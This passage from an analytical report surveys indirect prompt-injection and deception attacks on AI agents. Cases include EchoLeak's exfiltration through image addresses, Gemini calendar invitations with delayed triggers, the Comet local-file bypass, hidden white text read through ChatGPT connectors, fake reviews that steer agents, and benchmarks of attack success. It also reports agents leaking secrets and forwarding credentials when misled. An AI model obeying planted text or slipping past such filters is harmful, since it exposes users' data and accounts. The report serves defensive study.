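3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it in the web address of an image in its answer.
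4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request takes the information to the attacker.

Two other protections should have prevented the leak. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed those written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

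Copilot searches the mailbox instead of reading all of it, so a short email would match few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was presented as a guide to a different workplace topic and repeated the instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, but doesn't say how often. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, but the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email.

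Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public reports. Reddy and Gujral propose that assistants answer from internal sources by default, use outside mail only when the user asks for it, and avoid mixing the two. This would have stopped the attack however the attacker worded the email, because a question about leave would never have brought up a stranger's message. However, some ordinary questions need both kinds of source, such as whether a client's request fits the company's price list. Reddy and Gujral did not test their proposals.

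### Calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, mostly by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the victim asks about the week's events, Gemini reads the titles, including the attacker's. In most of the attacks, the instruction is to wait until the user next says a common word such as "thanks", and then do something.

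The delay gets around one of Google's safeguards. Gemini has separate components for the calendar, the smart home and the phone's apps. The calendar component cannot start the others, but it passes the event titles to a central model that can. When the user says thanks, the instruction is still in the central model's context, and the model carries it out.

In tests on the researchers' own accounts, Gemini opened a window, turned on a boiler, deleted an event and started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. It also opened web pages that revealed the phone's rough location and the titles of the user's meetings. The attacks that started other apps worked only on Android. The paper counts 14 attacks, but its text describes no new demonstration of three: phishing, false information saved in Gemini's memory, and an email worm.

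Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, based on their own scores for harm, cost and effort. They give no success rates, so their study shows that these attacks were possible in early 2025, but not how reliable they were. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that a question about the calendar is not guaranteed to set off the attack.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and filters for injected instructions. Confirmation should work well against the smart-home attacks, because someone who has just thanked an assistant for reading out their calendar will be surprised if it asks whether to open the windows.

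On 3 March 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) announced a group of flaws in AI browsers that it calls PleaseFix. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack using one of these flaws, which also began with an ordinary-looking invitation, this time to a job interview. The invitation contained instructions below a long stretch of blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed those instructions to the researchers' website. Instructions on that site led it to open files on the user's computer and send out their contents in a web address. This attack requires a website as well as an ordinary account.

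The researchers had set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many different requests. An attacker can do the same in private before sending the finished invitation to the real target. A provider might notice the testing, but the target would see only one invitation.

Perplexity changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open addresses starting with the prefix for local files. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that putting another prefix in front got around the block. On 13 February 2026, nearly four months after first reporting the problem, Zenity Labs confirmed that a second fix worked. A block like this doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it has to cover every way of writing the address. It also protects only local files, so an agent that obeys instructions in an invitation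 might still misuse the user's email.

### A document and a connected drive

In 2025, ChatGPT gained connectors, which let it search a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* shows how an attacker could exploit them by hiding instructions in tiny white text in a harmless-looking file. When a user uploads the file and asks for a summary, the hidden text tells ChatGPT that the request for a summary was a mistake and that the user urgently needs some API keys, which are codes that give programs access to online services. ChatGPT finds the keys in the user's Drive and puts them in the address of an image, so displaying the image sends the keys to the attacker.

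OpenAI already checked the address of each image before displaying it, and this check rejected the first address the researchers tried. They then put the image on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, and its new address passed. Azure lets customers log every request for their files, including any text added to the address, so the keys appeared in the attacker's log. As with EchoLeak, approving a website did not control who could receive data through it. Zenity Labs does not report a later fix.

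The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough for the attack to work, but in Zenity Labs' own demonstration, the victim uploads it. The difference matters because people choose what to upload, whereas a stranger who knows their email address can often share a file with them unasked. An assistant that searches the drive might still find a shared file that the victim never uploaded, much as Copilot found the EchoLeak email.

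### How often attacks on email agents succeed

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of how often the attacks work than these demonstrations, which don't measure it. The paper's revised version covers models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran 480 trials on agents built from six models and four open-source frameworks. A trial counted as a success only if the attack had a visible result, such as a private email arriving in the attacker's inbox.

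Emails that gave the agent orders in standard wording succeeded in 5–8% of trials, compared with 73.5% for emails disguised as errors from the mail system. Such an email might claim that the mailbox is full and that deleting old messages will fix it, so that the agent treats the deletion as necessary to finish the user's task. Success fell to 23% without the fake error, and to 40% when the error remained but the explanation of why the action was needed was removed.

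An agent can catch this lie by checking with the mail server, and a prototype that did so blocked the attack effectively. Other lies are harder to check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses test emails claiming that the user, a manager or company policy has already approved an action. These emails may not give the model any orders, and the harmless emails must contain the word "assistant" too. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have little to detect, because a false approval can read exactly like a real one.

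Wu and colleagues also hijacked all 63 working email applications they tested, in fewer than two attempts on average. Fifty-seven of them could act without asking the user to confirm. The researchers found the applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the results may not apply to the assistants built into Gmail or Outlook.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw with hostile emails that seemed to come from coworkers, each mixed in with 14–20 genuine emails. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes indirect attacks on agents doing legal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated computers.

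| Study | What it tested | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Emails disguised as mail-system errors, 80 trials per model | 57.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 85% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Wei and colleagues | Emails that seem to come from colleagues, 40 cases per model | 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (GPT-5.1) |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Indirect attacks during legal work | 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |
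| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | About 271,000 contest attempts on 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The contest's rates are much lower partly because they include every failed attempt, and partly because attackers had to hide what the attack had done as well as cause harm. The two email studies used attacks that the researchers had already refined, so their rates are probably a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve after practising in private. The contest's rates are probably a better guide to how often a single hasty email would succeed.

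Some of Wei and colleagues' results overstate what an email alone can do. In one attack, the agent rejected a fraudulent bank routing number that appeared only in an email, but accepted it after the researchers also planted it in meeting notes and other files. An outsider could not normally plant it there. The researchers also counted a secret as stolen if it appeared in a draft or report, even if it never reached an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or destroyed files in these tests, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of relevant cases.

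In the legal tests, the most successful attacks included making the agent send confidential emails to the wrong person or add damaging admissions to court filings. Each worked up to 88% of the time on the most vulnerable model. Agents that work for lawyers routinely draft filings and address emails, so a small change to a filing or an address may not look like a separate, suspicious action.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

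In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white text in a motion filed in Connecticut's Superior Court. As Techdirt reported, the instructions told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to help reverse a decision by the court's chief clerk. The judge found the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. The plaintiff's reply contained more hidden text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, the plaintiff filed two more documents, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a Nosferatu video.

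The plaintiff said the first instructions were an audit to check whether anyone was reading the requests, some of which the court had rejected with the single word "DENIED". The later messages were supposedly a joke. Nothing in the report suggests that an AI system followed any of the instructions.

A court has to read what the parties file, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring strangers. But it has other advantages over an email user. The person who files a document is usually identifiable, the other side gets a copy and has good reason to examine it, and judges can punish misconduct. A Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for the same trick earlier in 2026. But these deterrents work only if someone notices the text. A year before the Connecticut case, a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, warned that hidden instructions could bias an AI summary without the judge seeing them.

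Hidden text may affect an assistant's work even if the assistant refuses to obey obvious orders. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five visible problems and a hidden sixth. Neither assistant visibly complied with hidden requests to identify itself or provide a cryptographic signature, but both solved the hidden problem, while pointing out that it was not on the printed page. Howard ran each assistant only once on this version, so the test doesn't show how common the behaviour is. A hidden paragraph of argument in a legal brief might get into a summary the same way. Giving the assistant images of the pages would prevent it from reading white text on a white background.

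### Colleagues, permissions and contact lists

The sender decides whether to share a file, so being given read access is not evidence that the recipient trusts the sender. Giving someone edit access is better evidence of trust, since a user who lets a colleague edit a project plan presumably trusts that colleague with the plan.

Ravia calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source got the model to use private data that the source had no right to see. The same limit also applies to text from colleagues. An agent can use a colleague's notes to answer questions about the plan, but it should not follow an instruction in the notes to search the user's mailbox.

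Agents seem to give familiar names too much weight. Wei and colleagues ran eight data-theft cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with five planted secrets. When the workspace identified colleagues by name, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19. The researchers think the agent was matching senders to people it already knew about. A relevant job helped more than a senior one. A request from the treasurer worked, while one from the chief financial officer failed. An outsider can often learn from public profiles who does which job, but to send mail from that person's address, they would have to forge it, which mail systems often detect, or take over the account.

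Contact lists help keep strangers' text away from the agent. Google Calendar, for example, can limit automatically added invitations to those from senders the user knows. While developing their attacks, Wei and colleagues found that agents always rejected emails from unknown addresses. It is still better to enforce this rule in software than to rely on the agent. Anyone could send the email used in EchoLeak, but limiting Copilot's searches to mail from known contacts would have kept it out if a stranger had sent it.

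Known contacts can also be attackers. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a spouse, boss or coworker who wants to find out where the user is. They add that even a stranger may count as known after one earlier exchange. Zenity Labs points out that a malicious employee could plant instructions in every document they can edit.

An honest contact may send an attack without knowing it. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) describes manipulating an agent into sending phishing emails from its owner's account to the owner's contacts. The recipients see an email from the real address of someone they know. Forwarded documents create a similar problem, because a list of trusted senders can confirm that a colleague sent a supplier's PDF but not who wrote the text inside.

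Many people also can't limit themselves to known senders. Recruiters, support staff and courts have to deal with strangers. Other users may never change the default setting. Google warns that the stricter calendar setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some people from using it. A contact list is safest when it is used only to exclude strangers. If the agent also accepts instructions from everyone on the list, an attacker gains more by impersonating a colleague.

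## False reviews and listings that contain no instructions

False reviews and listings can mislead an agent that ignores every instruction from strangers, because the agent may still believe what strangers write. Suppose a rival falsely writes that a tour company's guides abandoned a family during a medical emergency. An agent looking for a tour has good reason to pick another company, and it is still doing its user's task when it does.

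*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) describes firms that already sell this as a service. They publish fake user reviews of fake brands so that search engines will find the reviews and language models will recommend the brands. *Voluntary Servitude*, citing that paper, reports that a single such page moved up to 27% of consumer recommendations to an invented product.

### An invented danger

*Voluntary Servitude*, which Zendel, Levy and colleagues published in November 2026, reports the fullest test of false reviews. They wrote 50 requests for a recommendation for each of ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers, cooking classes and wineries. With each request, a model received a page of reviews and listings a few thousand tokens long. A quarter of the reviews came from the attacker and promoted LocalGems, an invented company. An attack succeeded if the model named LocalGems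 as its main or only recommendation. Another language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 90.

The planted reviews made one of three kinds of claim:

- Safety claims accused the established companies of something dangerous, such as abandoning customers in an emergency.
- Authority claims said that an official body endorsed LocalGems. One reviewer posed as a ministry inspector.
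- Attribute claims compared the companies on specific points and preferred LocalGems. One reviewer posed as an archaeologist impressed by the guide's knowledge.

None of these reviews addressed the model. At least one urged readers to choose LocalGems, but honest reviewers give such advice too.

Across four of the six models, safety claims succeeded in 60.4% of trials, nearly as often as planted instructions (66.0%). To find out why the safety claims worked, the researchers replaced them with other text in the same place, using the same number of reviews. Models chose LocalGems 8.2% of the time when the reviews accused the established companies of being unethical rather than dangerous, 6.8% after plain praise, and 0.7% when nobody had tampered with the page.

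| Model | Safety claims | Authority claims | Attribute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 68.1% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 90.7% | 73.5% |

(DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama have identical figures in two columns, which may be a mistake in the paper.)

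Zendel and colleagues conclude that the attack uses a model's own caution against its user. Their controls show that an accusation works far better if it involves danger. But the table gives little reason to think that danger works better than other lies, since authority or attribute claims did better than safety claims on five of the six models. Detail seems to matter at least as much as danger. Specific comparisons succeeded 73.6% of the time on Grok 4.3, while plain praise averaged 6.8% on the models tested with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the researchers' explanation best, because it resisted most claims that did not involve danger.

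After a safety claim, models usually ruled out the established companies and chose from what remained. On four of the models, this accounted for 97–99% of successful attacks. After an attribute claim, models mostly kept every company under consideration but ranked LocalGems first.

The attack seems to work even when the attacker has written much less than a quarter of the reviews on a page, as will usually be the case. On a jeep-tour page with 120 reviews, four planted reviews succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. This test covered one service and only two models. Gemini chose LocalGems almost every time regardless of the number of planted reviews, so Grok's results are more informative. Grok's rate rose from 52% with four planted reviews to 64% with 32. Fake upvotes made little difference. Moving the planted reviews down from the top of the page lowered the success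 rate by at most ten percentage points.

A more serious limit is that most of the models were small and inexpensive. Larger models might be less likely to rely on a few alarming reviews, and the controlled tests did not include the strongest models available in 2026.

### Filters that look for instructions

Many products screen incoming text with a detector trained to recognise planted instructions. Zendel and colleagues ran their texts through two of these, ProtectAI's classifier and Lakera Guard, and estimated how well each attack would do behind them:

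success behind the detector = success without it × share of planted texts that pass

For safety claims and Lakera Guard, this gives 60.4% × 0.78 = 47.1%.

| Planted text | Success without a detector | Passed ProtectAI | Success behind ProtectAI | Passed Lakera Guard | Success behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claims | 60.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 78% | 47.1% |
| Instructions | 66.0% | 54% | 35.7% | 16% | 10.6% |
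| Complaints of misconduct | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 8.2% |

With a detector in place, safety claims were 1.7 to 4.4 times as effective as instructions. Lakera Guard flagged 22% of the safety claims, but also 8% of genuine reviews.

The larger ratio is probably too high. Multiplying by the pass rate treats the attack as one text that either gets through or doesn't, but the attacker in this study posts several reviews and the detector checks each one separately. If an attacker posts four sets of instructions and each has an independent 16% chance of passing, at least one will get through about half the time. If one is enough, instructions would succeed about 33% of the time behind Lakera Guard, and safety claims would keep nearly all of their 60%. The ratio would then be about 1.8. (Four similar texts may well pass or fail together, in which case the true figure is somewhere in between.)

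The instructions were also adapted from a 2024 paper, and nobody had reworded them to get past these detectors. An attacker who reworded them would narrow the gap further. The pass rates for safety claims are more informative, because those reviews got through without any tuning.

### Browsers and search engines

Zendel and colleagues also put a page of reviews online and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each kind of attack. When the attack used safety claims, Microsoft Edge's Copilot chose the attacker's listing in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. When the attack used instructions, Copilot chose the listing in 20% of trials, and Comet and the Codex browser never chose it. Brave's assistant chose it in every trial of both attacks.

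These results make it harder to attribute the whole effect to small models or artificial prompts. The test was still easy for the attacker because every company on the page was fictitious. An agent that already knew a company's reputation, or that checked a second site, might have given the accusations less weight. The agents only made recommendations, so the test does not show whether they would have booked anything.

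A false review works less often if the agent has to find it through a search. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered questions about taxis and jeep tours after searching nine or ten pages of reviews, two of which contained planted safety claims. A keyword search found at least one of the two planted pages for most questions, and attacks succeeded 30–57% of the time overall. A search that matched meaning rarely found either planted page unless it returned five pages. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time when it returned five pages and 1% when it returned one or three.

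In the settings where searches often returned a planted page, the model chose LocalGems in 49–66% of the cases where one appeared, compared with 98% when the researchers gave it the combined page directly. The clean pages returned by the same search probably lowered the rate. But two pages in ten is a large share, and an attacker on the open web would usually face far more competition.

### Asking for a second source

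Safety claims work mainly by getting the model to rule companies out, so Zendel and colleagues tried to block that step by adding a short instruction to the agent's prompt. It requires the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts closely resemble each other in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but may not rule a company out because of it without independent support.

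Across three models and three services, this cut the attack's success from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the invented danger in 98.4% of answers, almost as often as before, but the share that ruled out a company because of it fell from 90.9% to 4.0%. Gemini remained the most vulnerable, at 8.7%.

These attackers did not know about the instruction and kept posting the same reviews. An attacker who knew about it could use more accounts and vary the wording. Switching to authority or attribute claims might be enough, because the rule covers only safety claims. Those two kinds of claim had succeeded 68–91% of the time on Grok and Gemini, two of the three models in this test, and the researchers did not try the instruction against them. The instruction does begin with a warning about promotional claims, which might help a little.

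The rule also discounts honest warnings that no other reviewer has confirmed, such as the first report of a gas leak in a holiday cabin. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. A user who reads the agent's answer will probably see the warning and can decide whether to believe it, but a user whose agent books automatically may not see it. An untested compromise would be to let a single warning rule out a company but ignore the alternative that the same reviewer suggests. The user would still avoid a possible danger, and an attacker would gain much less from inventing one.

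### Reviews, listings and who bears the loss

A false review can hurt the shopper, a competing seller or the marketplace. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang et al., June 2026) introduces StakeBench, a benchmark that sorts attacks by which of these bears the loss. The researchers tested two agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a copy of an online shop. They wrote 13 kinds of hostile review and tried each on products from 12 categories. Depending on the agent and model, 42–69% of the attacks succeeded.

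Many of the reviews contained instructions, often disguised as notices from the shop or a delivery company, so that range doesn't measure how well false reviews work without instructions. The results for particular attacks are more useful. The averages below weight the four combinations of agent and model equally.

| Attacker's aim | Whose loss, according to Wang and colleagues | Average success | Lowest to highest |
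|---|---|---|---|
| Get a biased recommendation | Seller | 92% | 75–100% |
| Stop a purchase with a false safety or recall claim | Seller | 82% | 64–97% |
| Sell a different product through a false comparison | User | 76% | 53–89% |
| Get the user's personal details posted publicly | User | 18% | 0–44% |
| Get order or payment details posted publicly | User | 17% | 0–53% |

The attacks most like simple false reviews succeeded most often, though even these reviews may have contained some instructions. The agents were much less likely to publish private details, which no shopping task requires them to do. In another test, a review promoting a product of the kind the user wanted succeeded in 71–79% of runs, compared with 28–31% when it promoted a product from a different category.

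But the users in these tests had given their agents a lot of freedom. In the tests with induced purchases, the user had said the agent could buy a different product if the reviews recommended one. An agent that did so was carrying out its user's request with bad information. A user who names an exact product and doesn't mention reviews would presumably be harder to exploit this way.

When a false comparison leads the agent to buy a different product, the user may still get something decent, but the seller of the original product loses a sale and the marketplace's reviews become less useful to everyone. The user is unlikely to complain, because the agent bought the kind of thing they asked for. In the false-comparison tests, the attack disrupted the user's task in only about 10% of runs.

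Some of the benchmark's classifications of harm are debatable. Wang and colleagues count it as a loss to the seller when an attack makes the agent place several orders instead of one, although the user pays for the extra orders. They also say that nearly every attack harms the platform, but this follows from their definitions rather than from the experiment, because they assigned platform harms to each kind of attack in advance.

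All 13 kinds of attack in StakeBench used reviews. Its only test of what sellers can do with their own listings used three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added false bestseller badges to the photo of the 15-pack, the agent's least preferred option, and left the text unchanged. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the pack also had a low rating, the agent chose it in 23% of runs. The test was small, with 30 runs for each version and one agent using GPT-5, but the effect of the badges is far too large to be chance.

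Sellers may be able to promote an item by changing only its title. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier work in which this made a recommender based on a language model show the item more often, while the system's overall performance stayed about the same. A marketplace that monitored only overall performance might not notice.

A seller can exaggerate the merits of their own product but can't edit a rival's listing. Falsely claiming that a product is dangerous is therefore mainly a tactic for reviewers, who can write about anyone's product. A dishonest seller can do both by opening a reviewer account.

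### Whether deception is an attack on the agent

Piet and colleagues exclude planted testimony because it could also fool people. They call misinformation a problem of information integrity rather than agent security, and say that solving it requires ways of verifying content that are separate from how an agent carries out its tasks.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In their design for a tool that recommends products, a separate model call reads each review and returns only a summary under fixed headings such as price or ease of use, so an instruction in one review can't affect how the tool reads the others. An attacker can still make their own review score well under every heading, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because the attacker could get the same result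 by writing a good review.

This is a sensible limit on what a particular design can guarantee, since no design can establish whether a guide really abandoned a family. But the corroboration test is evidence against treating deception as outside the agent developer's responsibility. Both halves of the test used the same pages and the same lies, and changing the agent's prompt removed most of the harm. Piet and colleagues could reasonably reply that such a prompt is itself a way of verifying content and would work with any design, but the agent's developer would still have to add it.

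The boundary Piet and colleagues draw also depends on which of their two wordings is used. In one sentence they exclude content that "would deceive a human", and a few lines later content that "could also trick a human". The second wording excludes nearly everything, because almost any lie could trick somebody. Applying the first requires evidence about what people actually believe. One of their examples also fits the boundary poorly. A user asks for Reddit posts that recommend a single book, and someone words a post about many books so that it seems to recommend only one. They count this as outcome manipulation, although the post need not contain an instruction and might also mislead a hurried person.

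Zendel and colleagues did not show their reviews to people, so nobody knows how many travellers the same invented dangers would have put off. The best comparison of what sways agents and people is *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), by Cherep, Ma and colleagues. They gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of similar products and varied which product in a pair had a persuasive line under its title, such as a claim that it was a bestseller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

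A higher customer rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. It made 14 of the 17 models 34–81 points more likely to choose it. The persuasive lines changed people's choices by about 10 points. Only eight models were more susceptible to these lines than people were, and several of the others barely responded, although Cherep and colleagues describe agents as more susceptible on every measure. When both products had the same rating and price, the lines changed some models' choices by more than 50 points, but no people took that version of the test.

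The clearest difference is that agents rely much more on ratings than people do. Preferring the better-rated of two similar products is reasonable, but this heavier reliance means that a seller who buys fake five-star ratings may gain more from agents than from people. To some extent, users can change what agents rely on. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert endorsements nearly disappeared.

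Agents also seem less suspicious than people, although it isn't clear that suspicion helps. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 people and seven models to sort 25 genuine Amazon reviews from 25 written by ChatGPT. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and no model did better than 50%. People caught 36% of the fakes and the models only 9%, but people also rejected 34% of the genuine reviews, so they were more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. They tended to doubt praise and believe fake criticism, which suggests that an invented danger might fool them too. The models were from early 2025, and the task was to spot machine-written text rather than lies.

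People can check a review by opening the reviewer's profile, noticing that several accounts joined in the same week, or calling the company. Review platforms use similar signals to look for fakes. An agent could make some of these checks if its developer told it to, but the models in the main tests of *Voluntary Servitude* had only a page of text. A person skimming reviews on a phone may not make them either. People in the study by Meng and colleagues saw only the review and the product information, which was not enough for them to identify the fakes.

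Some models compare a review with other information on the page. In one StakeBench test, a false warning in a review led GPT-5 to cancel a purchase in 56% of runs when the review had a matching low rating, but in only 19% when it had a high one. Gemini 2.5 Flash cancelled in 86% of runs with either rating. A check like this gives little protection, because the attacker chooses the rating as well as the words.

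Scale is a better reason to treat deception of agents separately. Thousands of users may have agents that run on the same model and respond in much the same way, as Edge did when it chose the attacker's listing 20 times out of 20. A false review can mislead many people too, but they read it with different habits and degrees of patience. An attacker can also test a listing on their own copy of the product first, which is much harder to do with human shoppers.

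Automatic purchasing removes the user's last chance to question a purchase. In StakeBench, taking away the user's advance permission to pay reduced the success of one purchase attack from 78% to 66%, so permission made some difference but wasn't the main cause. Asking the user to confirm each purchase should help more, provided the request includes the agent's reasons. If it shows only a product and a price, the purchase may look normal, and the user won't know that the agent ruled out every established company because of four reviews.

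## What platform moderation can catch

An agent that reads four reviews accusing a tour company of negligence has little except their text to judge them by. The site that published the reviews also has records of the accounts that posted them, and can delete the reviews before an agent reads them.

### What a platform knows

| Record | What it may reveal | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
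| Account age and history | A week-old account that only ever praises one brand | Buy an old account, or post harmlessly for a while first |
| Posting times | Ten reviews in an hour after months with none | Spread the posts out |
| Links between accounts | The same 20 people reviewing the same obscure products | Use each account only once, which costs more |
| Purchases | A reviewer who never bought the product | Buy it and get a refund from the seller somewhere else |
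| Devices and connections | Several "customers" posting from one phone | Pay real people to post |

Purchase and device records are private, so an agent can't look them up. Reddit checks for suspicious signals as soon as someone creates an account, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit also plans to label automated accounts and to verify that users are human without asking who they are, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The human check applies only to accounts that already look suspicious, and it can't stop a marketer who pays people to post, because people run those accounts.

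### Why behaviour gives away more than wording

Someone who sells fake reviews tries to make them read like honest ones. If a filter starts flagging certain phrases, the seller can easily stop using them, but changing who writes the reviews is harder.

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good evidence of which Amazon sellers bought five-star reviews. In 2019 and 2020, research assistants visited private Facebook groups where sellers arranged these purchases, and recorded about 1,500 of the products on offer. A typical reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted the review, and then got a refund from the seller through PayPal, so Amazon's own records would show a real purchase.

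The researchers added 2,714 competing products for comparison and linked any two products that shared a reviewer. Products with bought reviews form dense clusters because their sellers hire from the same small pool of reviewers. Ordinary products seldom share many reviewers, since they draw them from millions of customers. The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using one kind of information at a time.

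| Information used | How often it ranks a random buyer of reviews above a random comparison product | Buyers caught | Comparison products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 89.0% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 87.4% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 85.7% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.2% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 93.2% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The classifier that used only words missed nearly half of the cheating sellers. It also flagged the fewest comparison products, although He and colleagues write that shared reviewers did best on every measure. The first column doesn't depend on how strict the classifier is, and the gap there is only about three percentage points. So the stronger argument for using behaviour is that it is hard to evade, because a seller has to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers to break up a cluster.

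False alarms would be a serious problem if a platform deleted reviews automatically. More than a third of the products in this study had bought reviews. If the real share were one in 20, then among 1,000 products, the classifier with all the information would catch about 42 of the 50 with bought reviews and flag about 113 of the other 950. Most of these flags would be wrong, so a flag is better used as a reason to investigate.

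*Voluntary Servitude* cites an earlier study of Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour identified fake reviews much better than their language did. That study counted a review as fake if Yelp had filtered it out. This weakens the evidence, because Yelp's filter may itself have relied on behaviour, and the study could not include fakes the filter missed.

These methods may do much worse against the attacks that agents are vulnerable to. The sellers in the Facebook groups bought only praise for their own products, so He and colleagues could not test their method on planted safety claims. A fake complaint costs more than fake praise because the seller has to pay for a rival's product, and the harm to that rival may mostly benefit other competitors. The method also needs accounts that review many products. Someone who uses four new accounts once, or posts a single Reddit comment, leaves almost no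 network to find.

### The r/biohackers case

In late May 2026, the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted two of its most popular subjects, peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are a broad group of compounds that includes approved drugs such as insulin as well as substances tested only in animals. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators restricted these subjects because companies selling the products were posting in the community to influence chatbots' answers.

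PPC Land (2026) reports that the moderators found some brands recommending their own products in comments, which one moderator regarded as ordinary marketing. The same moderator was more worried about campaigns that started with a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Many real members answered, which made the thread more likely to reach AI systems, and other accounts then mentioned the brand where the mention would look natural. The people running these campaigns had first "warmed up" the accounts by posting on unrelated subjects.

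The moderators came to rely on "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent members. PPC Land doesn't report how many posts were planted or trace any chatbot answer to one of them, so the case is good evidence that marketers were trying this but doesn't show how well it worked.

A moderator later sent 404 Media an example. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app while asking for advice about cholesterol. After the thread drew comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread.

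The new rule banned separate posts about peptides and hormone therapy and moved those discussions into weekly threads. Hormone therapy has established medical uses, as TechSpot points out, but the rule also stopped honest members from starting threads to ask about their own treatment. Answers in a long weekly thread are harder for the next person to find.

Reddit responded that its safety teams remove such content "at massive scale" using human review and automated tools, and that it gives moderators tools to detect likely spammers. It later added that trying to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice that a post isn't authentic.

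The rule probably has mixed effects on agents. A weekly thread covers many subjects under a general title, so a search for one compound may be less likely to return it. But the old threads remain, and agents may rely on them for longer now that there are fewer new ones. The rule also doesn't cover the vitamin D tactic, since that thread isn't about peptides or hormones.

### When moderators and agents see different text

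Moderators normally read a post as the site displays it, but an agent may receive the post's source, which can contain text that the site doesn't display. Moderators are unlikely to delete an instruction they can't see, which may help explain why most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were still online.

Google's spam rules list the usual ways of hiding text on a web page: making it white on a white background, putting it behind an image, positioning it off the screen, or setting its size or opacity to zero. Walsh (2026) says in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that the white-on-white trick is about 25 years old. Many forums don't let users choose the colour or position of text, but emails and uploaded documents usually do.

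A platform could remove most hidden text before anyone receives it:

1. When someone submits or edits a post, the platform's software renders it as a reader would see it.
2. The software compares the displayed words with the source.
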